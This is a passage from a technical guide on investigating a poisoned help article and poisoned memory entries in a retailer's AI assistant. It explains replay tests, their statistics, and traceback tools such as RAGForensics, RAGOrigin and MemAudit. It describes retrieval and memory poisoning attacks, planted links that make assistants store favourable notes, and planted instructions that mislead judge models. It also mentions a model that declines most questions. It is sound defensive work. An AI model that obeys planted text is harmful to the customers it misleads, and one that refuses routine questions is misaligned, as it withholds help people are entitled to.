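Saul writes that evidence nobody collected before the incident "does not exist". That is true of the exact text in a model's context, but other systems may have recorded part of what happened. The Coalition for Secure AI points to web server logs and database query logs. At the retailer, the publishing system's revision history could date the edit to 3 March and identify the account that made it, and the customer might have a screenshot of the conversation. A database log might show a request for the article a second before the answer.

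If the software did not log retrievals, the team can run the customer's question against its copy of the search index. If the search returns the altered article, the article could have caused the answer, but this is not proof, because the index may have changed since the customer got the answer, or the software may have added earlier parts of the conversation to the search.

If the customer's memory entries on 17 March don't mention 90 days, a later update may have replaced one that did. Nightly backups can narrow down when the assistant saved an entry, because an entry missing from one backup and present in the next must have been saved between the two. A log of writes may show which session introduced the text, even if retrieval left no record. If logs survive for only part of the period, the team can give a minimum number of exposed interactions but not a total.

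Most companies rent their model from a provider and cannot inspect it. The Coalition for Secure AI holds providers responsible for the model and its infrastructure, and holds customers responsible for managing prompts and context and detecting incidents. A retailer that assembles its own prompts can therefore record each model's context without the provider's help. OWASP recommends that customers log what they send and receive, along with the time, the model version, any error codes and which of their own systems made the request.

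Customers can also watch for changes in the model itself. OWASP suggests regularly asking it the same test questions, because a shift in the answers may mean that the provider has altered the model. This would help to distinguish a service-wide fault from a contaminated article, but only if the customer began testing before the incident and so has earlier answers for comparison.

The retailer is in a weaker position when a vendor runs the whole assistant, including its memory and document search. The retailer should write to the vendor at once, asking it to suspend automatic deletion and copy the stores before making repairs, because the vendor's engineers will also feel pressure to fix the fault first. OWASP advises customers to demand a root cause analysis and a detailed report, and to check what audit rights their contract gives them. Until the vendor's records arrive, the retailer may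 be able to prove what the assistant told the customer and what the article said that day, but not that the article was in the model's context.

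## Replaying the interaction with and without the stored context

Once the evidence is safe, the retailer's staff can replay the interaction by running the customer's question again with the recorded context either unchanged or deliberately changed. If the answer "90 days" keeps appearing while the altered article is in the context, and stops when staff remove the article, the article is causing the error. Staff need to run each version many times because a language model may give different answers to the same text.

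### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose the assistant, with the altered article in its context, says "90 days" in 70 per cent of its answers. A responder who replays the question once then has a 30 per cent chance of seeing a correct answer and dismissing the complaint. A wrong answer on the rerun is more informative. If the background error rate on refund questions were 2 per cent, a repeated error would rarely happen by chance, so it would suggest a lasting cause, though not whether that cause is an article, a memory entry or the model.

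In ordinary use, most of the variation between runs probably comes from the random draw that picks each token (a word or word-piece). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, gives an example with four candidate tokens, in which the likeliest has a probability of 87 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 64 per cent at 1 and 45 per cent at 2. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can diverge. A few different tokens can lead a support agent to escalate to a human instead of looking up an order.

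A model can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts overstates how often the substance changes.

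The researchers traced the variation to the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one ranks higher. The retailer's customer may have received a particular wording because of how many other people were using the service at that moment.

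Batching rarely changes which token a model picks at any single step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed texts singly and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19 per cent), all of them among the 4.3 per cent of steps where the two leading tokens were closest in score. Running the texts singly a second time changed nothing, which confirmed batching as the cause. These rare changes add up over a long answer. On school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of a small model's answers differed in at least one token when the batch size changed.

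*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the context contains two articles with conflicting figures, 90 days in one and 30 in the other, the probability of either figure could easily fall in that range.

### How far a hosted model can be made repeatable

Companies that rent out models promise little about repeatable outputs. In 2023 OpenAI added a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered developers "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still describes the feature as a best effort without a guarantee. Each response can also carry a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it, so a responder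 who logged the code on 17 March can see whether the configuration has changed since. OpenAI steers new projects to its newer Responses interface, where the user who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on its forum could not find a seed setting.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested the seed by requesting thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. The answers still diverged occasionally, at a small number of positions in the text. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that a higher limit on answer length generally makes the output less repeatable, even with a seed.

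Anthropic tells programmers that its models are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. The setting has no effect on some newer models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 accepts a temperature setting but ignores it without warning. A responder could therefore believe that the replays ran at temperature 0 when they didn't.

An operator that runs its own model can make replays more consistent. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate test, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when their model calculated with higher numerical precision, which took roughly twice the memory and computation.

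Even a perfectly repeatable replay would not settle the retailer's question, and it could mislead responders. If, with the altered article in the context, the model gives "30" a probability of 60 per cent and "90" a probability of 40 per cent, the assistant would answer 30 every time at temperature 0. The article would then look harmless, even though it misleads two customers in five. Responders therefore learn more by repeating the run with the settings that customers had. Seeds can also help them step through a particular failure.

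For some models, OpenAI's API can return the probability of each token in an answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives. A single replay could then show how close the assistant came to saying "30". Responders would still need the count across runs, because in other runs the assistant may word its answer differently or ask the customer a question first.

### The arms of the test

An arm is a set of replays that share the same conditions. The arms should differ in only one condition, so the retailer has to hold everything else constant. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if retrieval or memory has changed since the complaint, a rerun does not repeat the original interaction, because the model receives different text. They recommend freezing the context, the retrieved documents, the memory and the list of tools, and playing back recorded tool results. Playing back results also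 prevents a replay from issuing a real refund. If the original prompt contained the date, the replay should keep it as 17 March.

If nobody logged the retrieved text, the team has to use whatever a search of its copied index returns. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding harmful memory entries after an incident, leaves the memory store untouched until every replay is finished, so that an early deletion cannot affect later results.

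Five arms cover the causes in the opening table:

1. The recorded context, unchanged.
2. The same context without the customer's memory entries.
3. The same context without the retrieved documents.
4. A fresh account with no history, which asks the refund question in the same words and searches a copy of the shared knowledge base as it stood on 17 March.
5. The recorded context with an earlier model or configuration.

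Each cause should leave its own pattern. "Rarely" in the table means at about the background error rate.

| Cause | Recorded context | Without user memory | Without retrieved documents | Fresh account | Earlier model or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model error | Rarely wrong | Rarely wrong | Rarely wrong | Rarely wrong | Rarely wrong |
| Hostile text confined to one session | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Rarely wrong | Often wrong |
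| Contaminated memory entry of one user | Often wrong | Rarely wrong | Often wrong | Rarely wrong | Often wrong |
| Contaminated shared document | Often wrong | Often wrong | Rarely wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Contaminated standing instruction | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Rarely wrong with the old instructions |
| Service-wide fault | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Rarely wrong with the old model or software |

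Contaminated instructions and service-wide faults differ only in the last column. A team that restores last month's model and system prompt together will see the error disappear but won't know which one caused it, so it should change them separately. Real results are also messier than these patterns, because an older model may, for example, be more or less easily misled by the same article. No arm can show whether someone planted a text deliberately or got it wrong by accident.

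Removing all the retrieved documents takes away the correct articles as well as the altered one. The assistant might then invent a refund window, and responders could wrongly conclude that the documents didn't cause the errors. Responders get a cleaner comparison by removing only the altered article, or by swapping in its text from 2 March, which changes a single number in the prompt. Removing the article from the context shows how it affected this answer, while removing it from the index and searching again shows what customers will get after the repair, including the effect of any outdated article retrieved in its place.

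If the customer's file repeats the article's false claim, the assistant can still be wrong after the team removes only one of them. Adding a replay without both resolves this. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their replays, which remove entries one at a time and may work less well when several harmful entries support each other.

Recorded reasoning complicates replays in which the team has changed the context. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, which the software returns to them with the customer's next message. Anthropic calls these records thinking blocks, and according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, they now belong to one model and one conversation. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its interface drops a block replayed to an earlier model and checks that nothing before the block has changed. Removing an article from an early turn can therefore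 conflict with the reasoning recorded after it. Where the interface allows, the team can leave that reasoning out of every replay, so that the replays still differ only in the article, although none would repeat the original interaction exactly.

The runs must also be independent. If the response cache is on, 20 identical requests may return one stored answer 20 times, which counts as only one observation. If the assistant can write to memory, the first replay may influence the second. The team should alternate between arms instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a change in server load or in the model affects all of them. It should also decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as wrong. Any answer that promises 90 days is wrong, however it is worded. Referring the customer to the website is unhelpful, but it isn't the error under investigation. Whoever marks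 the answers should not know which arm each came from.

### Twenty replays of the refund question

The retailer replays the interaction 20 times with the recorded context and 20 times with the altered article removed. Other articles in the context still give 30 days. In this invented result, 14 of the 20 answers with the altered article promise 90 days, and none of the 20 without it do.

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising that split would be if the article made no difference. In that case, 14 of the 40 answers would have been wrong anyway, and chance alone would have decided which arm they fell in. This is like shuffling 40 cards, 14 of them marked "wrong", and dealing them into two piles of 20. There are 23,206,929,840 ways to place the 14 marked cards, and 38,760 of those put them all in the first pile, a probability of about 1.7 in a million. Having all 14 in the second pile is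 just as likely, so the total is about 3.3 in a million. This is the p-value, the probability of a split at least this extreme if the article had no effect. The test is exact because it counts the arrangements, while other tests use approximations that work badly with small numbers.

The probability that the article had no effect on the answers depends partly on what else the team knows, such as the edit on 3 March, so it isn't the same as the p-value of 3 in a million. The test shows that the article changes the answers in these replays, but the team still needs the log to show that the article was in the context when the customer got her answer.

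Weaker effects are easy to miss with 20 runs per arm. Five wrong answers in one arm and none in the other gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and four against none gives 0.11. In the *MemoryDojo* experiments, agents obeyed an ordinary hostile instruction in 14 to 24 per cent of the tasks where it came back. That rate would produce about three to five wrong answers in 20 runs, so this test could miss a contaminated memory of that kind. With 100 runs per arm, a similar rate would produce about 20 wrong answers, and 20 against none has a p-value below one in a million.

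Testing more arms also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which can approach one in five if a team compares four altered arms with the recorded one and accepts any p-value below 0.05. This is a serious concern for a p-value of 0.04 but hardly matters for one of 3 in a million.

With the article in place, 14 wrong answers in 20 give an estimated error rate of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. The repaired assistant's 20 correct answers are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent, or one customer in seven. At that rate, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5 per cent.

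The rule of three approximates the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* runs with no failures. The exact limit is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3. For 20 runs the rule gives 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 13.9. A retailer that wants to claim an error rate below 1 per cent needs about 300 runs without a failure.

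Those longer runs in a clean context also measure the background error rate. For this, they need to cover many wordings of the same kind of question rather than one customer's sentence, because wording affects both retrieval and the answer. The retailer could take 300 differently phrased refund questions from its logs and run each once against the corrected knowledge base. If 6 answers were wrong, the background rate would be about 2 per cent, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. The team can then compare the 14 wrong answers out of 20 with this rate. Without that comparison, it might blame an article for errors that the assistant makes anyway.

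### When the results are awkward

If the error does not recur in 20 replays of the recorded context, the retailer knows only that the assistant gets this question wrong less than about 14 per cent of the time. After 300 correct replays, it could put the limit near 1 per cent, and a random mistake would become the most likely explanation. Even a mistake with odds of one in 1,000 would happen about 40 times in 40,000 interactions, so one complaint is not surprising. But the replays may also lack whatever caused the failure. A cached answer never passes through the model, so replaying the context would not test it. A fault like Anthropic's in August 2025, which sent some requests to the wrong type of server, would not show up if all the replays reached healthy machines. Before calling the error isolated, the team should check that the log includes the whole prompt, that the original answer did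 not come from a cache, and that other customers had no similar trouble at the same hour.

In other cases the error returns at the same low rate in every arm. Suppose the assistant promises 90 days in about 2 per cent of replays, with or without the memory entries and the documents, on a fresh account and with last month's model. The stored text then doesn't explain the error. Each wrong answer is an isolated error, but the model has a lasting tendency to make it, so about one in 50 customers who ask next month will get the wrong answer too. It would be a mistake to close the complaint as a one-off, and wiping the memory wouldn't help. The retailer could have the software insert the refund window from a checked record, or try another model.

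If the earlier model or configuration does better, the cause is more likely a service-wide fault, but low error rates are hard to compare. A team needs about 2,300 runs in each arm to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 2 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent rate.

The error may also vanish because something has changed since the complaint. Replaying the question with the frozen context and on the live system helps to identify the change. If the frozen context still produces "90 days" and the live assistant doesn't, the stored text or the search index has probably changed, perhaps because an editor has already corrected the article. If the frozen context now gives 30 days, the team should suspect a change in the model or its settings.

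A provider can change the model without the customer doing anything. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud companies may silently put a new version behind the same model name. Providers sometimes announce these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update on 24 November 2026 to chat-latest, a name that always points to the company's current ChatGPT model, and says regular updates will continue. An assistant built on that name could stop making an error overnight while the false article stayed in the knowledge base. The retailer's own staff can have the same effect by returning to a prior model, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists as a containment step.

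A replay on the exact version that served the customer would settle whether the altered article caused the error. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites performance differences between providers running identical models, so the same model from another company is a poor substitute. If the original version is no longer available, replays can show how the present model treats the altered article, but not how the assistant would have answered on 17 March without it.

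## Tracing the error to a particular memory entry or document

Replays can show that the retrieved documents or the customer's memory entries caused the wrong answer. Staff then have to find which document or entry was responsible, a step called traceback.

The retailer's staff could start by searching the handful of articles in the customer's context for "90 days". That may be enough if the logs are complete and the assistant repeated its source word for word. It works less well if the false text says "three months", or if several articles mention 90 days for other reasons, such as warranty claims. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that matching keywords from the texts against the wrong answer wrongly flagged between 9 and 49 per cent of harmless texts, depending on the attack and the document collection.

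### Judging the documents one by one

The paper's main contribution is a method called RAGForensics. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents, as the retailer's assistant does. RAGForensics needs the user's question and the wrong answer. If the assistant normally receives *K* texts per question, the method has four steps:

1. Retrieve the *K* texts that rank highest for the question.
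2. Show each text separately to a second language model, the judge, together with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the text pushes towards that answer.
3. Set aside every text for which the judge says yes.
4. Search again without those texts, and repeat until the judge has passed *K* texts as harmless.

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives five articles per question. The first search returns the altered article among the five, and the judge flags it. The second search returns an outdated article in its place that also gives 90 days, and the judge flags that too. None of the five articles from the third search supports the wrong answer, so the process stops.

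Under its instructions, the judge must ignore its prior knowledge and whether the answer is correct. A general-purpose model can't be expected to have information about this retailer's refund window, and the aim at this stage is only to find which texts lead to "90 days".

The researchers tested the method on three public collections of questions, each with millions of texts to search. They planted five false texts for each targeted question and collected 50 wrong answers per collection for each of three kinds of attack. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged the texts. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of the texts correctly, wrongly flagged up to 2.7 per cent of the harmless ones and missed up to 3.2 per cent of the planted ones. With GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o as the judge, the worst rates were 5.0 per cent wrongly flagged and 7.6 per cent missed. All three models date from 2024 or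 earlier, so a current judge might do better or worse.

Asking the assistant which texts it used takes less computation, but in two of the three attacks this missed between 17 and 33 per cent of the planted texts.

### When the wrong answer survives

Some wrong answers don't come from the documents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues identify these by removing every text the judge flagged and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it.

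This rule fails if the judge has missed a contaminated text. Every wrong answer in the study came from a real attack, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the wrong answer remained after the removal in 6 to 12 per cent of cases. Anyone applying the rule would have blamed the model for all of these. On the other two collections, no wrong answer remained.

Many of the same researchers later found attacks that defeat RAGForensics much more often. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against four attacks in which planted texts make the assistant refuse to answer. It missed 54 to 87 per cent of the planted texts on two collections. Across five collections, the assistant still refused in 55 to 97 per cent of cases after the texts it identified were removed. The researchers think instructions in the planted texts misled the judge. A responder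 who followed the rule would have blamed the model for most of these refusals.

The wrong answer can also persist because it came from a store the search didn't cover, such as the customer's memory entries, the system prompt or the response cache. As with any replay, repeating the question only once proves little.

If the wrong answer disappears, staff have good evidence that at least one of the removed texts caused it, but not that anyone planted that text. RAGForensics labels every flagged text "poisoned", but the judge checks only whether the text supports the wrong answer, so an outdated article gets the same label as a sabotaged one. The retailer would need the revision history to see that one article changed on 3 March and that the other had listed 90 days ever since the old policy was in force.

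The judge may flag a text that is true. Suppose one article correctly says that customers can return Christmas gifts for 90 days, and the assistant wrongly applies this to a coat bought in March. Deleting the article would leave the assistant unable to answer questions about returning gifts. The method usually flags only a few texts, so someone can read them all before deleting any.

Removing the false texts also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the RAGForensics tests, the assistant then answered correctly in only 40 to 56 per cent of cases on two collections and 80 to 84 per cent on the third. Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised this to between 96 and 100 per cent by adding a correct text with a special tag and telling the model to prioritise tagged texts. Whoever writes that text must know the right answer, and anyone who discovered the tag and could edit the knowledge base could tag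 a false text too. The retailer can more simply put the correct number back in its article.

### Searching further and locating the words

Zhang, Xin and colleagues instead propose RAGOrigin, which looks further down the search results. It splits the ranked texts into batches of *K*, gives the model one batch at a time, and checks whether the wrong answer appears. It stops once half of the batches tested so far have failed to produce the error. With batches of five, the search ends after 10 texts if only the first batch produces the error, and after 20 if the first two do and the next two don't. This can catch a planted text that ranks sixth or seventh and would otherwise move into the top five once staff removed the texts above it.

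Each text in that range then gets three scores:

- how closely it matches the question, according to the assistant's own search system;
- how well it helps a small language model to predict the words of the question;
- how likely the small model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that text.

The three scores use different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each one to the number of standard deviations above or below the average, then takes their mean. A clustering program divides the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and RAGOrigin treats the high-scoring texts as the source of the error.

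In tests with nine attacks on five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of harmless texts and missed at most about 1 per cent of planted ones. With the flagged texts removed, the attacks succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases. Tracing one error took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and cost less than 0.05 US cents in calls to GPT-4o-mini.

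RAGOrigin's clustering step always produces two groups, so it would flag some documents even if none had contributed to the error. The method also missed up to 80 per cent of the planted texts when the researchers limited the search to the top five, probably because all five were often planted and the program still had to put some of them in the harmless group. Responders should therefore use RAGOrigin only after replays have shown that removing the documents stops the error. It also can't distinguish deliberately planted documents from neglected ones, since an outdated article that answers the question directly would probably score high on all three measures.

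RAGForensics and RAGOrigin trace errors to whole texts, although the retailer's altered article contains only one wrong number. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which searches for the exact characters responsible. It needs a log of the full prompt. It hides parts of that prompt and reruns the model each time. It first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked text that contains it. If the error persists, it hides whole texts, then sentences, then phrases. Finally, it repeatedly cuts the chosen phrase in half and keeps the part responsible for the error, down to a minimum of four characters.

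In the paper's example, an assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, although one of its three retrieved texts correctly gives Canberra. Hiding each text in turn identifies a false "reference note" as the cause, and further replays narrow the cause down to part of one sentence. At the retailer, the same process should end at the words "90 days" in the altered article. Staff could then check the revision history for those words. If the 3 March edit changed them, staff would know both the cause of the error and which account made the edit.

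Cui and Liu measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked characters that were planted with the share of planted characters that were marked. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over six models, RAGCharacter scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on one collection and between 0.69 and 0.96 on another, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored at most 0.14 on the first collection, but the comparison is unfair because they mark whole passages. Versions that the researchers adapted to mark short extracts scored between 0.36 and 0.82 on the same collection, using four of the models.

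These results cover only errors in which the assistant repeated a false answer from a retrieved text. A mistake pieced together from several passages would be harder to trace. GPT-5 mini also produced few errors to study, since it declined to answer in 88 to 97 per cent of cases and repeated a planted answer in only 3 to 10 per cent. With a model this cautious, a contaminated article might lead customers to complain that the assistant won't tell them the refund window, rather than that it gave them the wrong one.

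### Screening without a known wrong answer

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all start from an answer that someone has reported. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which checks the retrieved texts before the model answers. It looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several texts, because attackers often plant several documents that give the same false answer.

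For each text, the software measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". The measure is the size of a gradient, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes when the token's numerical representation changes slightly:

influence(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = ‖∇<sub>x<sub>i</sub></sub> log *P*(*y* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>)‖

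Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the representation of the *i*th token, *n* is the number of tokens and *y* is the opening phrase. The software picks out the five most influential tokens in each text, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and shortlists those that recur in enough of the texts. It then repeats the measurement with each shortlisted phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If influential words again recur across the texts, TRACE raises an alarm.

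The results depend on how many of the five retrieved texts must share the words. With a threshold of three texts in the first pass and two in the second, TRACE detected over 90 per cent of attacks for nearly all the models and collections. With thresholds of four and three, it detected 88 per cent and gave false alarms for 13 per cent of clean questions. At that rate, the retailer would have had about 5,200 false alarms in 40,000 interactions even with a clean knowledge base. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen and investigating further whatever it flags.

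Harmless documents can also agree with one another. When the researchers tested TRACE on 17 questions for which at least three genuine texts supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. They acknowledge that TRACE cannot determine whether the agreement it detects is true or false, harmless or malicious.

TRACE would be a poor choice for the retailer because it would probably miss a single altered article and might raise a false alarm over several correct articles that all say 30 days. The researchers haven't validated it for isolated planted texts. It also needs gradients from inside the model, which companies that rent out models don't normally provide.

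### Removing one memory entry at a time

If the replays point to memory, staff can remove one entry at a time and see whether the answer changes. MemAudit gives each entry an influence score on this basis:

influence = harm observed − harm after removing the entry and replaying

Tan and colleagues score harm as 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant's memory about the customer contains a false note about a 90-day refund window and a true one saying that she prefers store credit. The assistant promised her 90 days, so the harm is 1. Without the false note, it says 30 days, so that note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. Without the note about store credit, it still promises 90 days, so that note's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. If staff are explaining several bad answers, the software adds up each entry's influence scores across them.

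Because answers vary between runs, staff can compare error rates instead of single answers. If removing an entry lowers the error rate from 70 per cent to zero, its influence is 0.7. Testing one complaint with five retrieved entries would take 120 replays if staff ran 20 with nothing removed and 20 with each entry removed in turn.

MemAudit also checks whether entries contradict each other. It builds a consistency graph that links entries on similar subjects, and a model trained to recognise contradictions compares each linked pair. For each pair, the software multiplies the strength of the contradiction by the similarity of the two entries. An entry's anomaly score is the sum of these products across all its links. If three entries give a figure of 30 days and one gives 90, the 90-day entry contradicts three others, while each of the others contradicts only one. A correct entry would also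 get the highest score if it contradicted three wrong ones.

The software rescales the two scores to make them comparable and combines them:

suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × anomaly

The method then removes the entries with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that plants harmful records through ordinary messages. The table shows attack success rates on GPT-4o. In the first task, the agent answered questions, and attackers had planted 20 per cent of its memory. In the second, the agent shopped online, and attackers had planted 15 per cent of its memory. An attack on the shopping agent counted as successful only if the agent bought the attacker's product.

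| Entries removed | Question answering | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83.3% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 74% | 87.3% |
| Those with the highest influence scores | 32% | 48.3% |
| Those with the highest anomaly scores | 46% | 47.2% |
| Those with the highest combined scores | 0% | 0% |

Deleting entries at random did not help, so MemAudit's success came from choosing the right ones. But its perfect results depended heavily on the weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.4, attacks succeeded 34 per cent of the time in question answering and 36 per cent in shopping. With 0.8, the rates were 29 and 31 per cent. An operator with a different kind of memory would have to find a suitable weight by planting test entries in a copy of its own store. For a DeepSeek model with 20 per cent of its memory poisoned, the paper also gives conflicting attack success rates after the clean-up,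 10 per cent in one place and 0 in another.

### When bad entries support each other

MemAudit stopped working when about a quarter of the memory was poisoned. On GPT-4o, when attackers had planted 25 per cent of the question-answering memory, 60 per cent of attacks still succeeded after the clean-up. For the shopping agent, with 24 per cent planted, 86.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the clean-up had made no difference.

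Suppose entry A in a customer's memory reads "refund window is 90 days" and entry B reads "customer has three months to return purchases". Either entry alone would lead the assistant to promise 90 days.

| False entries left in memory | Answer | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 days | 1 |
| B only | 90 days | 1 |
| A only | 90 days | 1 |
| Neither | 30 days | 0 |

Removing A leaves the harm at 1, so A's influence is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of B. Both entries therefore get the same influence score as the harmless note about store credit, although removing them together would solve the problem. The consistency graph may not reveal them either, because A and B agree with each other. Tan and colleagues explain the collapse similarly, suggesting that beyond a certain point the planted entries form a group that looks like an alternative truth. This is their interpretation, since they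 calculated influence only by removing one entry at a time.

Such duplicates can appear without further attacks, because an agent may copy a false entry itself, as in the *MemoryDojo* experiments.

A quarter of the store is probably not a safe limit for other systems. The assistant sees only the entries it retrieves, so whether one-at-a-time removal works depends on how many of those are false. It could fail with just two false notes about refunds in a store of 1,000 entries if the assistant retrieved both whenever the customer asked about refunds.

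If the assistant answers correctly in a replay without any memory, but still makes the error whichever single entry staff remove, several entries are probably supporting the same answer. Staff can feasibly test combinations of entries when the list is short. Five entries can be removed in 31 combinations, including 10 pairs, while twenty entries give more than a million combinations, including 190 pairs.

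Replaying the question with only one entry in memory at a time is quicker. A and B each produce "90 days" on their own, so this method identifies both. RAGForensics avoids the problem in a similar way, because its judge reads each text separately. RAGCharacter keeps the first passage hidden while it searches for a second, for up to three rounds.

Testing each entry by itself has the opposite weakness: it misses entries that cause an error only in combination. Suppose one entry wrongly records the customer as a Gold member, and another correctly records that Gold members get 90 days. Neither entry alone would lead to the wrong promise. Removing either one stops the error, so one-at-a-time removal finds both. Staff who suspect several entries should therefore run both tests.

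### Deleting entries or rolling back the store

Deleting only the entries that caused the error preserves everything else the assistant has learned about its users. It is the better choice if staff have traced the error to a few entries and can show, on a copy of the memory store, that removing them stops the error. They should test the copy with differently worded questions.

Rolling back means restoring the whole store from a copy made before the contamination. Staff don't have to identify every bad entry, so a rollback is more suitable when errors continue after several rounds of deletion or when false entries keep turning up in new wording. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning up the entire store once poisoning is too dense for their method.

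Restoring memory from a backup erases good entries written since the backup was made, such as a customer's new delivery address. Staff also need to know when the first bad entry appeared, which may be long before the first complaint, because a backup that already contains that entry will restore the error. A rollback doesn't fix an outdated article, because its earlier versions contain the same text.

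With good provenance records, staff can combine the two approaches. They restore the old copy, then add back the later entries that someone has checked or that came from sessions where the false text never appeared.

The retailer can restore the 2 March wording of one article without rolling back the rest of its knowledge base. Customer memories may need more work. If the assistant saved notes about the 90-day window for 40 customers, each in a session that had retrieved the altered article, staff could find and correct those notes individually. If it instead saved the false rule in a memory shared by all customers, and later sessions copied the rule in different words, restoring the shared memory to its 2 March version would be safer, even though the retailer would lose about two weeks of useful entries.

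Some of the 40 notes, such as "told customer she has until 1 June", may accurately record a false promise. The retailer may need that record if she asks for a refund in May, so staff shouldn't simply delete it. They could replace it with a note saying that the assistant gave her that date by mistake and that a person must handle her refund.

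## Finding the other interactions that were affected

The retailer's staff have traced the wrong answer to the altered help article. To find the other customers misled by the article, they list every interaction whose context included it, then check which of the answers were wrong.

### The look-back search

A look-back search covers the period in which the assistant could have used the false text. The revision history dates the edit to 3 March, but if the search index updates overnight, customers may not have received the false text until 4 March. The index and the response cache may also keep supplying it after an editor corrects the article. Where the times are uncertain, staff should search the longer period, because reading a few extra interactions takes little time, while missing one day could leave out about 86 exposed ones.

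Staff then search the retrieval log for the article's identifier and altered version, and use the session numbers to find the customers. Some software retrieves 20 candidate articles and passes only the best five to the model, so staff should count an interaction only if the article was among those five. The search returns 1,200 interactions, probably from fewer than 1,200 people, because some customers wrote more than once. Visitors who never logged in may have left no address. Staff should also check every other edit from the account that changed the article, since a second false article would need its own search.

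The log has to show both that a search took place and what it returned. In one of Leong's experiments, the agent searched its memory in all 324 sessions. Those searches returned the planted text in all 108 sessions of one group, whose memory store contained it, and in none of the 108 sessions of another, whose store did not. Anyone who counted only the searches would have treated both groups as exposed.

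Microsoft has published searches of past records for web links designed to plant favourable notes about companies in AI assistants' memory. Two of the searches list emails and Teams messages with a link that opens an assistant and contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Another lists the users who clicked such a link, if the organisation had Microsoft's link-checking service switched on. The searches cover a week by default and can go back 30 days. A click doesn't prove that the assistant stored the note or that the note changed a later answer, so someone should still check the assistant's memory for each user listed.

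### Separating exposed from affected

An interaction can be exposed to the false text without being affected by it, because the model may ignore the text or not need it. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) makes the same distinction for decisions that depend on a fact that has since changed. A link from the fact to a decision is a reason to review the decision, but doesn't prove that the decision is wrong.

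The retailer's staff could read all 1,200 exposed conversations, but they want a quick estimate first. They pick 200 at random, decide in advance that any promise of 90 days counts as wrong, and find 46 wrong answers, or 23 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 29 per cent. That range implies roughly 210 to 350 affected customers across all 1,200 conversations, if each customer wrote only once.

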